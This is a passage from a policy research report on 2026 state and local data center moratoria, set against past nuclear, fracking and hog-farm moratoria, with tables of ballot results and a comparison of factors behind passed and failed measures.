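Legislators were still becoming less friendly to the industry. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviewed 473 data center bills from the 2026 sessions and found that about 11 percent created or increased incentives, down from about 32 percent of 308 earlier bills. Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, but the change is too large for that affiliation to explain. Many legislators who were not ready to block construction were willing to stop subsidizing data centers.

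### Texas pauses and resumes

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for re-election, halted approvals for data centers seeking to connect to the grid until regulators had audited them. The legislature was not due to meet until January 2027. Texas had the country's second-largest data center market, with 335 facilities operating and at least 248 more planned. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* that more than 1,800 projects of all kinds were waiting for grid connections. They had requested a total of 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak demand, and Abbott put data centers' share of new requests at about 90 percent. Many of these projects will probably never be built.

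Industry leaders supported the audit. *Texas' data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy watchers doubted it would do much to slow growth. If industry leaders had expected a long halt, they would have had good reason to fight the audit.

Abbott extended the pause on September 21, ordering the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data center projects until the reviews were complete. In October, two advocacy groups found that some construction permits had gone through the agency's automated filing system despite the order. The agency suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and required paper applications.

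Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause "a scam" and predicted that he would lift it the day after the election. She beat him on November 3. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, gives the sequence that followed:

- On November 5 the grid operator reported that it had answers from 433 of the 465 large power users it had contacted.
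- On November 13 Abbott's office told the environmental agency that the operator had finished gathering information.
- By November 16 the agency was issuing permits again.
- The operator planned to publish its findings on December 10, almost four weeks later.

The permit pause lasted less than eight weeks and ended before anyone outside the government could read the audit. Abbott had set the condition for lifting the pause and could also decide when the state had met it. One of the first permits afterward was for a gas-fired plant of about 750 megawatts to serve SpaceX's proposed data center at Starbase, in the Rio Grande Valley.

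Texas shows that a governor will sometimes pause a very large industry, at least during a campaign. It is weaker evidence that a state with such an industry will keep the pause in place. The New York order has lasted longer but affects far less existing business.

Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the AI infrastructure companies plan to build in the United States would be in Texas, so her decision could matter more to the industry than Hochul's. She takes office on January 19, 2027, a week after the legislature convenes, and can replace Abbott's directives immediately. But she has softened her tone since winning: she told CNN that she does not hate data centers, and told a Houston television station that she wants "a partnership that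 benefits Texans".

### Local moratoria

Towns and counties have acted much faster than states. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had recorded 28 local data center measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. That total includes regulations as well as moratoria, so there were fewer actual pauses, but no good separate count exists. In Colorado alone, at least 18 municipalities had paused construction by the end of November, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026). As recently as July, CoStar News' *New York becomes first state to pause new data center development* (2026) had counted more than 150 local governments considering restrictions.

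Local pauses typically begin as one did in Lysander, a town near Syracuse where a developer wanted to build a 300-megawatt data center on 120 acres. More than 350 residents came to a town board meeting in May 2026 to oppose the project, and the board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium. The board was responding to local voters about a single project, whereas a state legislator has to weigh that kind of opposition against unions, utilities and districts that want the investment.

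St. Lawrence County, New York, the site of the proposed Massena project, declined to adopt a moratorium in June 2026 but passed a resolution encouraging its towns to consider their own.

A local pause can also weaken the case for a statewide one. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent in 2026, argued that local governments should be free to make deals with technology companies. Legislators who dislike both data centers and moratoria can likewise leave the decision to towns. But developers can then move to the next county, which gives supporters of state action an argument for statewide rules. In New York, Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund warned that separate town rules might just shift projects from one place to another.

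### What the polls measure

A Gallup survey from March 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area. Inside Climate News reported that more than 60 percent of Republicans were opposed, citing a Gallup poll published in May that is probably the same one. In California, a July survey by the Public Policy Institute of California found that more than three-quarters of residents opposed new data centers in their region, according to Lansing.

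People who oppose a data center near their homes may not support a statewide moratorium, because they may still want data centers elsewhere in the state for the tax revenue. Answering a poll also carries no risk for respondents, whereas a legislator who votes for a pause may lose the support of a union or a major employer.

Only two of the 14 states passed a moratorium. Far more would likely have done so if a poll of this kind were enough to pass one. California's fracking debate showed a similar gap between opinion and votes.

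The issue did become more important to voters during 2026. In an NBC exit poll that Mesa cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of those voters may have been thinking about jobs or chatbots rather than data centers. Still, voters backed restrictions on data centers in nearly all the local ballot measures decided that day.

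### Proposals for 2027

When Hochul signed her order, AI advocates feared it would embolden Democrats in other states, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). By Lansing's count, almost a dozen other governors from both parties had signed orders restricting data centers or their tax incentives by December. Many of these orders may deal only with incentives, so each should be checked before it is counted as a moratorium.

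Legislators in several states are preparing bills for the sessions that begin in January:

- **Virginia.** Lawmakers have proposed several moratorium bills, according to Henrico Citizen's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session*.
- **New Mexico.** Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democrat, is working on a moratorium bill, as Davis (2026), in *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session*, reported.
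- **Colorado.** Legislators are drafting a moratorium on hyperscale data centers after two competing data center bills died in 2026. Governor-elect Phil Weiser has promised to sign regulation, which is not the same as promising to sign a pause.
- **Washington.** Environmental and economic justice groups want a three-year moratorium on all new data centers. Governor Bob Ferguson prefers regulation and an end to a tax break worth $25 million a year.
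- **California.** Activists are seeking a statewide moratorium, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has given no sign of supporting one.

The prospects for a moratorium have changed more in Georgia than in most states. Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat who campaigned for a statewide pause, won the governor's race. In 2026, a moratorium needed the support of a Republican legislature and a Republican governor. Bottoms could sign a bill if the legislature passed one, or try to pause state permits by order, as Hochul did.

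In Washington and California, the governor's position gives legislators the option of voting for stricter rules on electricity costs, water and disclosure instead of a moratorium, and telling voters that they have acted. California's legislators chose regulation over a moratorium on fracking in 2013. Ferguson said he wants Washington to adopt the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country. If he gets them, some of the pressure for a pause may go away, unless residents decide that the rules have not kept data centers out of their towns.

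## What happened when voters decided?

Between 1976 and 1992, voters in 12 states decided 21 statewide measures to restrict or close nuclear power plants and approved only four. On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against development in 40 of them. Opponents of each industry put most of the measures on the ballot, so the choice of questions can't by itself explain the difference in results.

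### Twenty-one votes on nuclear plants

The 21 votes are all those on Ballotpedia's list except the ones that dealt only with waste, mining or electricity rates. Idaho's Nuclear Energy Initiative passed in 1982, but it probably restricted nothing, since no published list of states with nuclear restrictions includes Idaho.

| What the measure would have done | Approved | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Closed a running plant, or stopped it until conditions were met | None | Maine 1980, 1982 and 1987; Oregon 1986 and 1992 (two measures); Massachusetts 1988 |
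| Put an existing or half-built plant at risk | None | California 1976; Missouri 1980; Oregon 1990 |
| Restricted new plants only | Hawaii and Montana 1978; Oregon 1980; Massachusetts 1982 | Colorado, Montana, Oregon and Washington 1976; South Dakota 1980 |
| Required legislative approval, with unclear effects on existing plants | None | Arizona and Ohio 1976 |

Voters rejected all ten measures that threatened a plant already running or under construction. The best evidence that this threat mattered comes from Oregon and Massachusetts, where voters restricted new plants and later refused to close existing ones, four times in Oregon's case.

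Sparing existing plants was not enough to win, though. At least four measures that spared them lost in 1976. From 1978 on, four out of five such measures won. The exception was in South Dakota, which had no nuclear plants. The measure there threatened a different industry, because it would have required a public vote on uranium mines and mills as well as on future reactors (Associated Press, 1980).

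The Three Mile Island accident explains these votes as poorly as it explains the dates of the state laws. Voters approved two of nine measures before the accident and two of twelve after it, though the comparison is a little unfair because the later measures were more ambitious.

The type of measure predicts defeat well but success poorly. Predicting that every restriction on new plants would pass and everything else would fail gives the right result for 14 of the 19 measures whose effects are clear. Predicting defeat every time does slightly better. The best rule combines type with date. It predicts success only for restrictions on new plants after 1976, and it is wrong only about South Dakota. But such a rule is easy to find once the results are known, and there were only four successes to fit.

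### Proposition 15

California voted first, in June 1976. Supporters of Proposition 15 called it a set of safety rules, and opponents called it a shutdown. The timetable of forced cuts in output, as the Environmental Law Reporter set it out, favors the opponents' description:

- After one year, existing plants would have had to cut output to 60 percent of capacity if the federal limit on accident liability still applied to them.
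- After five years, existing plants would have lost another 10 percent of capacity each year until they closed in June 1987.

The first cut was likely because Congress had extended the liability law by an overwhelming majority in December 1975, and a utility would have had legal difficulty waiving the limit by itself. Voters who worried about losing electricity from working plants had therefore understood the measure correctly.

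Voters had limited campaign spending through an earlier initiative, but the state's supreme court struck down the limits as a violation of free speech. That allowed the industry to spend its full $7 million, against the supporters' $1 million. A federal energy agency also shipped nearly 80,000 pro-nuclear pamphlets to California that April, which raised suspicions in Congress.

Proposition 15 lost by 4,048,355 votes to 1,950,430, or 67.5 percent to 32.5 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. More than a million people would have had to switch sides to change the result. The money probably widened the margin, but other factors contributed. The legislature had just passed its milder bills, and Pacific Gas and Electric, which was not a neutral judge, thought the campaign for the initiative was badly managed and inconsistent.

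*Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative*, a survey of Sacramento County, found that conservatives were more likely to oppose the measure. The county voted against it by 60 percent to 40, a narrower margin than the state's.

### Montana votes twice

Montana's voters rejected Initiative 71 but approved Initiative 80. Both votes came before Three Mile Island, and the state had no reactors, so neither an accident nor a threat to a working plant can explain the different results.

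| | I-71 (1976) | I-80 (1978) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 120,557 (40.7%) | 177,778 (65.1%) |
| No | 175,925 (59.3%) | 95,179 (34.9%) |
| Conditions | An end to federal liability limits, tested safety systems, secure waste storage | Similar conditions on liability, safety and waste, and a bond |
| Final decision | The legislature and a state board | A statewide vote |
| Choice on the ballot | "To ban nuclear power" until conditions were met | To give voters "power to approve or reject" a plant |

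The counts come from Ballotpedia's *Montana I-71, Legislative Approval for Nuclear Facilities Measure (1976)* and *Montana Empowering Voters to Approve Proposed Nuclear Facilities, I-80 (1978)*. I-80 won 57,000 more yes votes than I-71 even though about 23,500 fewer people voted on it, so lower turnout can't account for the reversal.

In *An Old Bait and Switch*, a column supporting the repeal of I-80, Skinner (2021) calls the second initiative "barely changed" and credits its success to packaging. He is about half right, because the conditions were similar but I-80 changed who would decide. The initiative's opening section, reprinted in Montana Code Annotated's *75-20-1201. Purpose* (1999), reserves to the people "the exclusive right" to determine whether major nuclear facilities are built. Skinner objects that no plant could ever have met the conditions, so the promised vote would never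 have taken place. He may well be right, given how long the country has gone without a permanent disposal site for its nuclear waste.

The campaigners did not choose the word "ban" in 1976. The attorney general's original summary of I-71 said it would require legislative approval for a nuclear facility. A replacement summary said it would do so by "banning nuclear power plants" until Congress removed the liability limits. A lower court ordered the state to print the original. Less than six weeks before the election, the Montana Supreme Court reversed that order in *Jordan Kemmis v. Murray Woodahl* (1976) because the original could mislead voters.

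After losing, the organizers researched what Montanans wanted. *No Radiation Without Representation* (Spence and Ploeger, 2021) quotes one organizer, Matthew Jordan, as saying the research showed that voters wanted to decide for themselves whether a plant should be built. Jordan hitchhiked around the state collecting signatures for the new version, which carried 55 of 56 counties. Spence and Ploeger wrote for an environmental group that opposed the repeal, but the organizers' redrafting fits their account.

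Campaign money doesn't explain the switch. Montana banned corporate contributions to ballot campaigns until the courts threw out the ban in 1976, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. Companies were therefore free to spend against I-80. Its opponents raised a record amount, Spence and Ploeger write, but still lost by 30 points.

Prominent Democrats and the Republican nominee for the U.S. Senate also endorsed I-80, as a former campaigner recalled in Missoula Current's *Montana bill wrongly overturns right of voters to decide nuclear energy*. These endorsements may have helped, and the new design probably made them easier to get, because a politician can support letting people vote on a reactor without taking a position on nuclear power.

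The offer of a vote most likely won over people who would not support a ban. The record doesn't show whether they responded to the real change in who decided or to the friendlier wording, because both came at once. But the measures that passed in Oregon and Massachusetts also promised a statewide vote, whereas the 1976 measures typically relied on legislators. Hawaii's successful amendment is an exception because it left the decision to the legislature.

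The Montana legislature repealed the voter approval requirement in 2021. The bill's sponsor argued that most of I-80's supporters had not known what they were voting for. An attempt to let voters reverse the repeal failed to reach the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Montana Voter Approval for Nuclear Facilities Referendum (2022)*.

### Maine Yankee

Maine's voters considered closing the state's only nuclear plant three times. The official counts are in Maine State Legislature's *Votes On Maine Initiated Bills, 1911-*:

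| Year | For closing the plant | For keeping it open |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 161,181 (40.9%) | 233,198 |
| 1982, with five years' notice | 201,617 (44.0%) | 256,124 |
| 1987 | 162,902 (40.9%) | 235,069 |

Opponents of the Maine Yankee plant lost the 1987 vote, although Ballotpedia lists the measure as "Approved". The ballot, reprinted in the Maine Secretary of State's *Special Election, November 3, 1987* (1987), asked whether voters wanted to "let any power plant like Maine Yankee operate" after July 1988 if it made high-level waste. A majority voted yes, which kept the plant open.

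Support for closure in 1987 was the same as in 1980, although the federal government had since angered many people in Maine by considering the state for a nuclear waste repository. Opponents of closure argued mainly about cost. The Christian Science Monitor's *Maine Yankee power plant's future rests in the hands of voters* (1987) reported that replacement electricity had cost an extra $200,000 a day during a five-month shutdown earlier that year, and that the governor's representatives warned of rate increases of up to 50 percent. Supporters of closure dismissed the estimates as the utility's assumptions. The plant's owners had paid for large advertising campaigns before the first two votes, according to the Initiative and Referendum Institute.

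The same voters were much more receptive to a measure like Montana's. In 1985 they could choose one of two proposals for public votes on the disposal of low-level radioactive waste, or reject both. About 77 percent chose one of the proposals.

### Forty-one votes on data centers

The 2026 measures were local, and most concerned facilities that nobody had built yet. Voters approved 27 of the 28 that would have limited development and defeated all 13 that would have allowed or supported it. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the results:

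| Type of measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Full bans on data centers | 5 approved |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large data centers only | 12 approved |
| Six-month moratoria, all in Maine | 3 approved |
| Required voter approval for large projects | 2 approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 approved |
| Advisory votes against data centers | 2 approved |
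| Advisory votes in support of data centers | 7 defeated |
| Rezonings and other approvals for particular sites | 6 defeated |
| Review of industrial projects, including data centers | 1 defeated |

The last of these votes, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Six local votes earlier in the year had also gone against data centers, and three more were due in December.

Voters approved 17 full or partial bans, so the tendency of some people to vote no when they are unsure about a ballot question can't explain these results. That tendency would help defeat a ban as well as a rezoning.

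Still, the figure of 40 out of 41 is weak evidence of how a typical American town would vote. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy 2026) cites a September count in which residents had placed 31 of 38 measures on the ballot by petition and local governments the other seven. Residents are most likely to start a petition where a developer has proposed something unpopular, and to finish it where many of their neighbors will sign. A town that welcomes a data center, or has never been offered one, usually holds no vote.

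The results are also not all independent. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 of the 41 measures in Ohio, including four rezonings in the city of Wilmington. Nine of the 41 were advisory, but they don't account for the lopsided result, since the tally without them is 31 out of 32.

Selection by petitioners can't be the whole explanation either, because nuclear opponents also chose where to petition and lost most of their votes. A statewide campaign has to persuade people who live far from any proposed site and may worry more about electricity prices or jobs, while a town vote mostly involves the people who would live near the building. A statewide vote also lets an industry spend its money on one large contest. The 2026 measures had the further advantage of targeting new projects, while many of the nuclear measures would have closed working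 plants.

No state voted on data centers in 2026. Ohio came closest, with a proposed constitutional amendment to ban those above 25 megawatts, the threshold several Ohio cities used in successful bans. Its backers needed 413,487 signatures by July 1 and did not get them. An October poll found 71 percent of Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban, so the backers may have lacked money, time or organization more than support. But that support may not extend to a ban written into the constitution.

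The backers now hope to reach the November 2027 ballot. In Massachusetts, an initiative filed in August 2026 would require a data center to have the approval of two-thirds of local voters, and certifications about its power and water supply, before it could receive a local permit. If the initiative qualifies, it will appear on the ballot in November 2028 and test whether letting voters decide is as popular for data centers as it was for nuclear plants in Montana.

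## Which events and coalitions separate the moratoria that passed from those that failed?

The four common explanations for why a moratorium passes are that an accident shocks the state into acting, the industry is too small to resist, the campaign finds allies in both cities and the countryside, and the measure is mild. The record gives some support to the explanations based on a small industry and a broad coalition, and very little to the one based on accidents. Mild measures have no clear advantage over stricter ones, except that voters and legislators rejected every measure that would have closed working facilities.

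### Thirty-two measures compared

The table below covers 16 measures that took effect and 16 that did not. It leaves out most of the nuclear laws and many of the ballot measures, because few accounts name their supporters, and New York's data center bill, because the governor has not acted on it. The codes follow these rules:

- Trigger: "accident" means a major accident or spill at the same kind of facility within the previous three years. For reactors, that means Three Mile Island or the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine. "Project" means a proposed facility or a wave of proposals. "Other" covers everything else, such as a rival ballot measure or an expiring pause.
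- Industry: "large" means that the state was a leading location for the industry or had several such facilities under construction. "Small" means fewer facilities, or only leases, applications and proposals.
- Coalition: "broad" means that the backers included people with an economic stake (such as business owners, farmers, unions, tribes or the industry itself) or many politicians from both parties. The governor doesn't count. "None found" means only that no such backers are on record.
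- Governor: what the governor did. "Not reached" means that the bill died in the legislature.
- Severity: a "short" pause lasts two years or less. An "open-ended" one lasts longer, or until someone meets a condition or wins a vote. A "ban" stops new projects with no way to lift it. A "closure" would also shut working facilities.

| Measure | Trigger | Industry | Coalition | Governor | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
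| **Took effect** | | | | | |
| California, nuclear bills (1976) | Other | Large | None found | Signed | Open-ended |
| Montana, nuclear initiative (1978) | Other | None | Broad | Ballot | Open-ended |
| Oregon, nuclear initiative (1980) | Accident | Small | None found | Ballot | Open-ended |
| Minnesota, nuclear plants (1994) | Project | Small | Broad | Signed | Ban |
| North Carolina, hog farms (1997) | Accident | Large | Broad | Signed | Short |
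| Wisconsin, sulfide mines (1998) | Project | Small | Broad | Signed | Open-ended |
| New York, fracking freeze (2008) | Project | Small | None found | Imposed it | Open-ended |
| Vermont, fracking (2012) | Other | None | None found | Signed | Ban |
| New Jersey, fracking (2012) | Other | None | None found | Cut it from a ban | Short |
| Maryland, fracking pause (2015) | Project | Small | Broad | Let it pass unsigned | Short |
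| Maryland, fracking ban (2017) | Other | Small | Broad | Signed | Ban |
| Washington, fracking (2019) | Other | None | None found | Signed | Ban |
| Oregon, fracking (2019) | Other | None | None found | Signed | Open-ended |
| New York, cryptocurrency mining (2022) | Project | Small | None found | Signed | Short |
| New York, data center order (2026) | Project | Small | None found | Imposed it | Open-ended (expected to last about a year) |
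| Texas, data center order (2026) | Project | Large | Broad | Imposed it | Open-ended |
| **Failed** | | | | | |
| California, Proposition 15 (1976) | Other | Large | None found | Ballot | Closure |
| Montana, nuclear initiative (1976) | Other | None | None found | Ballot | Open-ended |
| South Dakota, nuclear initiative (1980) | Accident | None | None found | Ballot | Open-ended |
| Maine Yankee (1980, 1982, 1987) | Accident (1980, 1987) | Small | None found | Ballot | Closure |
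| New York, fracking bill (2010) | Project | Small | Broad | Vetoed | Short |
| California, fracking bills (2013, 2014) | Other | Large | None found | Not reached | Open-ended |
| Virginia, fossil fuel projects (2019) | Project | Large | None found | Not reached | Ban |
| Vermont, fossil fuel infrastructure (2019) | Other | Small | None found | Not reached | Ban |
| Florida, fracking (2019) | Other | None | None found | Called for it | Ban |
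| North Carolina, existing hog lagoons (2023) | Other | Large | None found | Not reached | Closure |
| Colorado, oil and gas permits (2024) | Other | Large | None found | Not reached | Ban |
| Maine, data centers (2026) | Project | Small | None found | Vetoed | Short |
| Virginia, data centers (2026) | Project | Large | None found | Not reached | Short |
| Georgia, data centers (2026) | Project | Large | None found | Not reached | Short |
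| South Dakota, data centers (2026) | Project | Small | None found | Not reached | Short |
| New Hampshire, data centers (2026) | Project | Small | None found | Not reached | Short |

The table omits many failed bills, so its even split between successes and failures is not an estimate of how often moratoria pass.

### Do accidents cause moratoria?

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some change political agendas and policies. A later overview, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, adds that their effects vary over time and across policy areas. An accident may therefore help get a bill introduced but do little to get it passed.

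The table fits that distinction. The measures that took effect followed two accidents, seven projects and seven other triggers, and the counts for the failed measures are the same. The exact match is luck, but the table shows no sign that accidents help a measure pass once someone has proposed it.

Most of the moratoria that passed did not come soon after a major accident. At most four of the 16 states that restricted new reactors acted within three years after Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, and no major accident preceded the measures on fracking, sulfide mines or data centers. North Carolina's pause on hog farms and Oregon's 1980 nuclear vote best fit the theory that accidents prompt moratoria.

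Accidents were not enough to pass ballot measures either. Voters approved one of the seven statewide nuclear measures they decided within three years after either of the two major accidents, and three of the other 14. However, five of the seven post-accident measures threatened an existing plant. Counting lesser accidents would not change the conclusion, since voters rejected all seven nuclear measures on state ballots in 1976, the year after a fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

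An accident is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a moratorium.

### Most threatened communities do not mobilize

McAdam's *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* describes a study that bears on whether a risky project provokes opposition even without an accident. The sociologists McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied 20 communities where developers had proposed major energy projects, each of which federal regulators had judged to pose significant environmental risks. They chose the communities by the proposals, whether or not anyone had protested, since researchers who start from well-known protest movements miss the places where nobody mobilized.

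Only one of the 20 communities produced what McAdam counts as a movement, and 24 of the 28 protests took place there. In almost a third of the cases, residents came to see the project as a source of jobs. *To Act or Not to Act*, an article on what appear to be the same 20 communities, uses a looser definition and counts movements in 10 of them. The result therefore depends heavily on the definition, but half the communities did not mobilize under either one.

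*Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) covers 649 energy projects that met organized resistance and finds that over a quarter were canceled, suspended or delayed. The rate among all proposed projects is presumably much lower, since many never meet resistance.

McAdam concludes that people respond to a threat as they understand it, and that somebody has to persuade them it is a threat. Organizers also do better working through an existing group than building a new one. By that account, an event's effect depends partly on how organizers use it.

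### A film and local fracking bans

*Gasland*, a 2010 documentary by Josh Fox, gave opponents of fracking such an event. It presented evidence that fracking could contaminate drinking water, and local groups showed it in libraries, schools and cinemas. *No Fracking Way* (Vasi et al., 2015) tracked 3,322 cities in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia from July 2010 to May 2013, recording each day whether a city had a nearby screening, held an anti-fracking event or adopted a ban. The paper estimated how each factor changed the rate of anti-fracking events and bans, holding the others constant.

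| Factor | Estimated effect, converted to percentages |
|---|---|
| A screening within five miles in the previous two months | 45% more anti-fracking events |
| A screening within five miles in the previous four months | 19% more anti-fracking events |
| Twice as many anti-fracking events | About 70% higher rate of adopting a ban |
| Unemployment one percentage point higher | About 22% lower rate of adopting a ban |
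| Water contamination from fracking within five miles | No clear effect on events or bans |

Cities near a screening of the film were also more likely to adopt bans. Accounting for anti-fracking events reduced the estimated difference by only about a fifth, but it was no longer statistically significant. The film seems to have helped people organize, which made bans more likely, and it may also have influenced local officials in other ways. Its effect on organizing was small after about four months.

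Activists may have shown *Gasland* where people were already angry, which would make the screenings look more powerful than they were. Vasi and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing similar cities with and without screenings, and they still found an effect over two months. Their method can't rule out unmeasured differences between the cities, such as an unusually energetic organizer.

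Cities near contaminated water adopted bans at a higher estimated rate, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Contamination had almost no measured effect on protests.

### Do moratoria pass where the industry is small?

Measures took effect in 13 of the 22 cases where the industry was small or absent, and in 3 of the 10 where it was large. If industry size made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

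The three exceptions among large industries each had unusual help:

- California's nuclear bills were a milder alternative to an initiative that voters were about to decide.
- North Carolina's hog farm pause had supporters among farmers' neighbors and golf resort owners.
- Industry leaders in Texas supported the data center audit behind the governor's order.

There were more exceptions in the other direction, where the industry was small but no moratorium passed. Florida had almost no fracking, and South Dakota and New Hampshire had few data centers. Vermont's bill on fossil fuel infrastructure threatened few companies but many households that heat with oil or gas. A small industry is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a moratorium to pass, because legislators still need a reason to act even when there is no large industry to oppose them.

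Local decisions in New York give a better test, because only some of the state's many towns had much to gain from drilling. Between March 2010 and July 2013, 164 of the state's 994 towns and cities (16.5 percent) banned or paused fracking. Of the 65 within 10 miles of a proposed well, only three (4.6 percent) did. After adjustment for population, education, voting and other differences, bans and pauses were most common about 40 miles from the nearest proposed well and less common farther out. People 40 miles away could worry about their water but had little prospect of royalties.

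Within about 40 miles of a proposed well, residents who lived closer were as likely to start a campaign for a ban as those farther away, but they were less likely to win. Campaigns formed in 245 towns and cities across the state, and 81 of the campaigns had failed by July 2013.

Landowners who expected to profit were probably a large part of the reason some towns did not adopt bans. In counties where these landowners had formed coalitions to bargain with gas companies, towns adopted bans at about half the rate of otherwise similar towns. Bans that passed near proposed wells were also more contentious. Town boards split in seven of the 12 recorded votes within 20 miles of a proposed well, whereas 85 percent of recorded votes statewide were unanimous.

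The unemployment result from Vasi and colleagues fits the same explanation, since a town that needs jobs gives up more by refusing them. This kind of evidence is stronger than the state table because it compares hundreds of places under the same state law. But town boards answer to far fewer people than legislators do, so the effect may not be the same size in statehouses.

### Do broad coalitions win?

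Seven of the eight measures with broad support took effect, compared with nine of the 24 with no record of such support. This difference is the largest in the table but also the least reliable.

The best examples of alliances between rural and urban groups are those behind Wisconsin's mining law, North Carolina's hog farm pause and Maryland's 2015 fracking pause. Each included people who lived or worked near the proposed facilities and people elsewhere in the state. Such an alliance isn't necessary, since Vermont and Washington banned fracking without any known support from a rural industry, though neither state had drillers to oppose the ban.

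A broad coalition was not enough to enact a fracking pause in New York in 2010. The state Senate passed the pause by a wide margin when the two parties held nearly equal numbers of seats, so many Republicans must have voted for it, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Coalitions may look more important than they are because journalists and campaigners write more about winning campaigns, which makes the allies of a losing bill easier to miss. Politicians also join a measure once it looks likely to pass. For example, many of the Wisconsin senators who had voted to amend the mining bill against its sponsors' wishes still voted for the final bill.

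The local studies offer some independent evidence that broad coalitions help. Vasi and colleagues found that cities with more nonprofit organizations of all kinds held more anti-fracking events and were more likely to adopt bans. The number of environmental groups had no clear effect on events or bans. A town with active churches, clubs and charities may simply be better at organizing on any issue.

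A coalition can also grow by making an issue more partisan. In a report by WRVO (2013), a public radio station in central New York, Rich Stedman of Cornell University observed that local groups had turned fracking from a neighborhood complaint into a larger issue by linking it to climate change and renewable energy. Town bans also became more partisan over the same period. In early 2010, towns with more Democratic voters were no more likely than others to adopt a ban. By July 2013, towns with a Democratic vote share about 12 points above average adopted bans at 2.4 times the rate of towns with an average share.

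That change brought in supporters who lived far from any proposed well, including in towns with no gas under them. It probably helped in a state where Democrats were strong, but it could drive away the rural Republicans a moratorium needs in a state where control is divided.

### The governor's part

Legislatures can override a governor's veto, but no measure in the table became law that way. In practice, every measure that passed without going to the voters needed the governor's consent, and governors imposed three of the 16 successes themselves.

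A governor's position before a bill reaches them is better evidence of their influence than their signature, because signing a bill is part of how it becomes law. Governor Hogan accepted Maryland's fracking ban when the Senate had enough votes to override him. Florida's governor called for a fracking ban but didn't get one, so a governor's support isn't enough.

Governor Mills of Maine vetoed a pause because of a single $550 million project, but Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers* reports that she supported a pause in principle and signed a separate law denying state tax incentives to data centers. Forecasters may therefore learn little from a governor's support for a pause unless they also know which projects the bill would stop.

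### Do mild and temporary measures win?

Short pauses took effect less often (four of 10) than open-ended measures (eight of 11) or bans (four of eight). One of the open-ended measures, New York's data center order, could be counted as short. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) describes it as lasting up to a year, but the order has no fixed end date and runs until the state finishes a study. Counting it as short would change the figures to five of 11 short pauses and seven of 10 open-ended measures.

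Either way, the gap is weak evidence about whether mildness helps a moratorium pass. Five of the six short pauses that failed were data center bills from 2026, and some of the open-ended measures were governors' orders, which didn't need a vote. Without the governors' orders, the figure for open-ended measures is five of eight, however one codes New York's order.

Even a very short pause can fail. By March 2026, MultiState was tracking 14 data center moratorium bills in 11 states, with terms ranging from three months in Illinois to four years in Vermont, and none had passed its first chamber. Virginia's one-year bill also failed, although its sponsor belonged to the majority party and represented Loudoun County, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers.

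Making a moratorium short may not win it many votes. In South Dakota, opponents of a one-year pause argued that a statewide moratorium would interfere with local governments, an objection that a shorter pause would not have answered.

Mildness seems to matter more in comparisons between versions of the same measure. New Jersey's governor rejected a permanent fracking ban but accepted a one-year pause. In Maryland, the 2015 fracking pause gained votes in the House after the Senate weakened it. New York's cryptocurrency bill failed as a three-year pause and passed as a two-year one, although a year of further campaigning may have mattered as much. Concessions seem to help a measure that is already close to passing, but not one with little support.

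Strict measures have also passed. Maryland, Vermont and Washington banned fracking outright, and Minnesota banned new reactors as part of a deal that let a utility keep an existing plant open.

Sparing working facilities seems to be the only condition close to necessary for a moratorium to pass. All three entries coded as closures failed, as did every other nuclear ballot measure that threatened an existing plant. New York's cryptocurrency law came closest to an exception because it barred permit renewals as well as new permits, but it did not directly order any plant to close. Owners, workers and customers can all see what they would lose from a closure, whereas the people who would work at an unbuilt plant don't yet know that a moratorium would deny them a job.

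### What predicts opposition to data centers?

Research on data centers has so far done more to describe opposition than to predict it. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to classify 798 posts about data centers on Reddit, a discussion site. Opposing posts outnumbered favorable ones by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments. The researchers grouped the opposing arguments into four main subjects:

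| Subject | Share of opposing arguments |
|---|---|
| Use of water, electricity and other resources | 42.8% |
| Secrecy and disputes over siting | 34.2% |
| Political opposition to data centers | 13% |
| Political and corporate accountability | 8% |

These shares suggest that developers who negotiate in secret create some of their own opposition. But the 2.6 to 1 ratio is not a reliable measure of national opinion, because Reddit's users are not typical of the country and the labeling rules counted as opposition even posts that only reported a data center's rejection.

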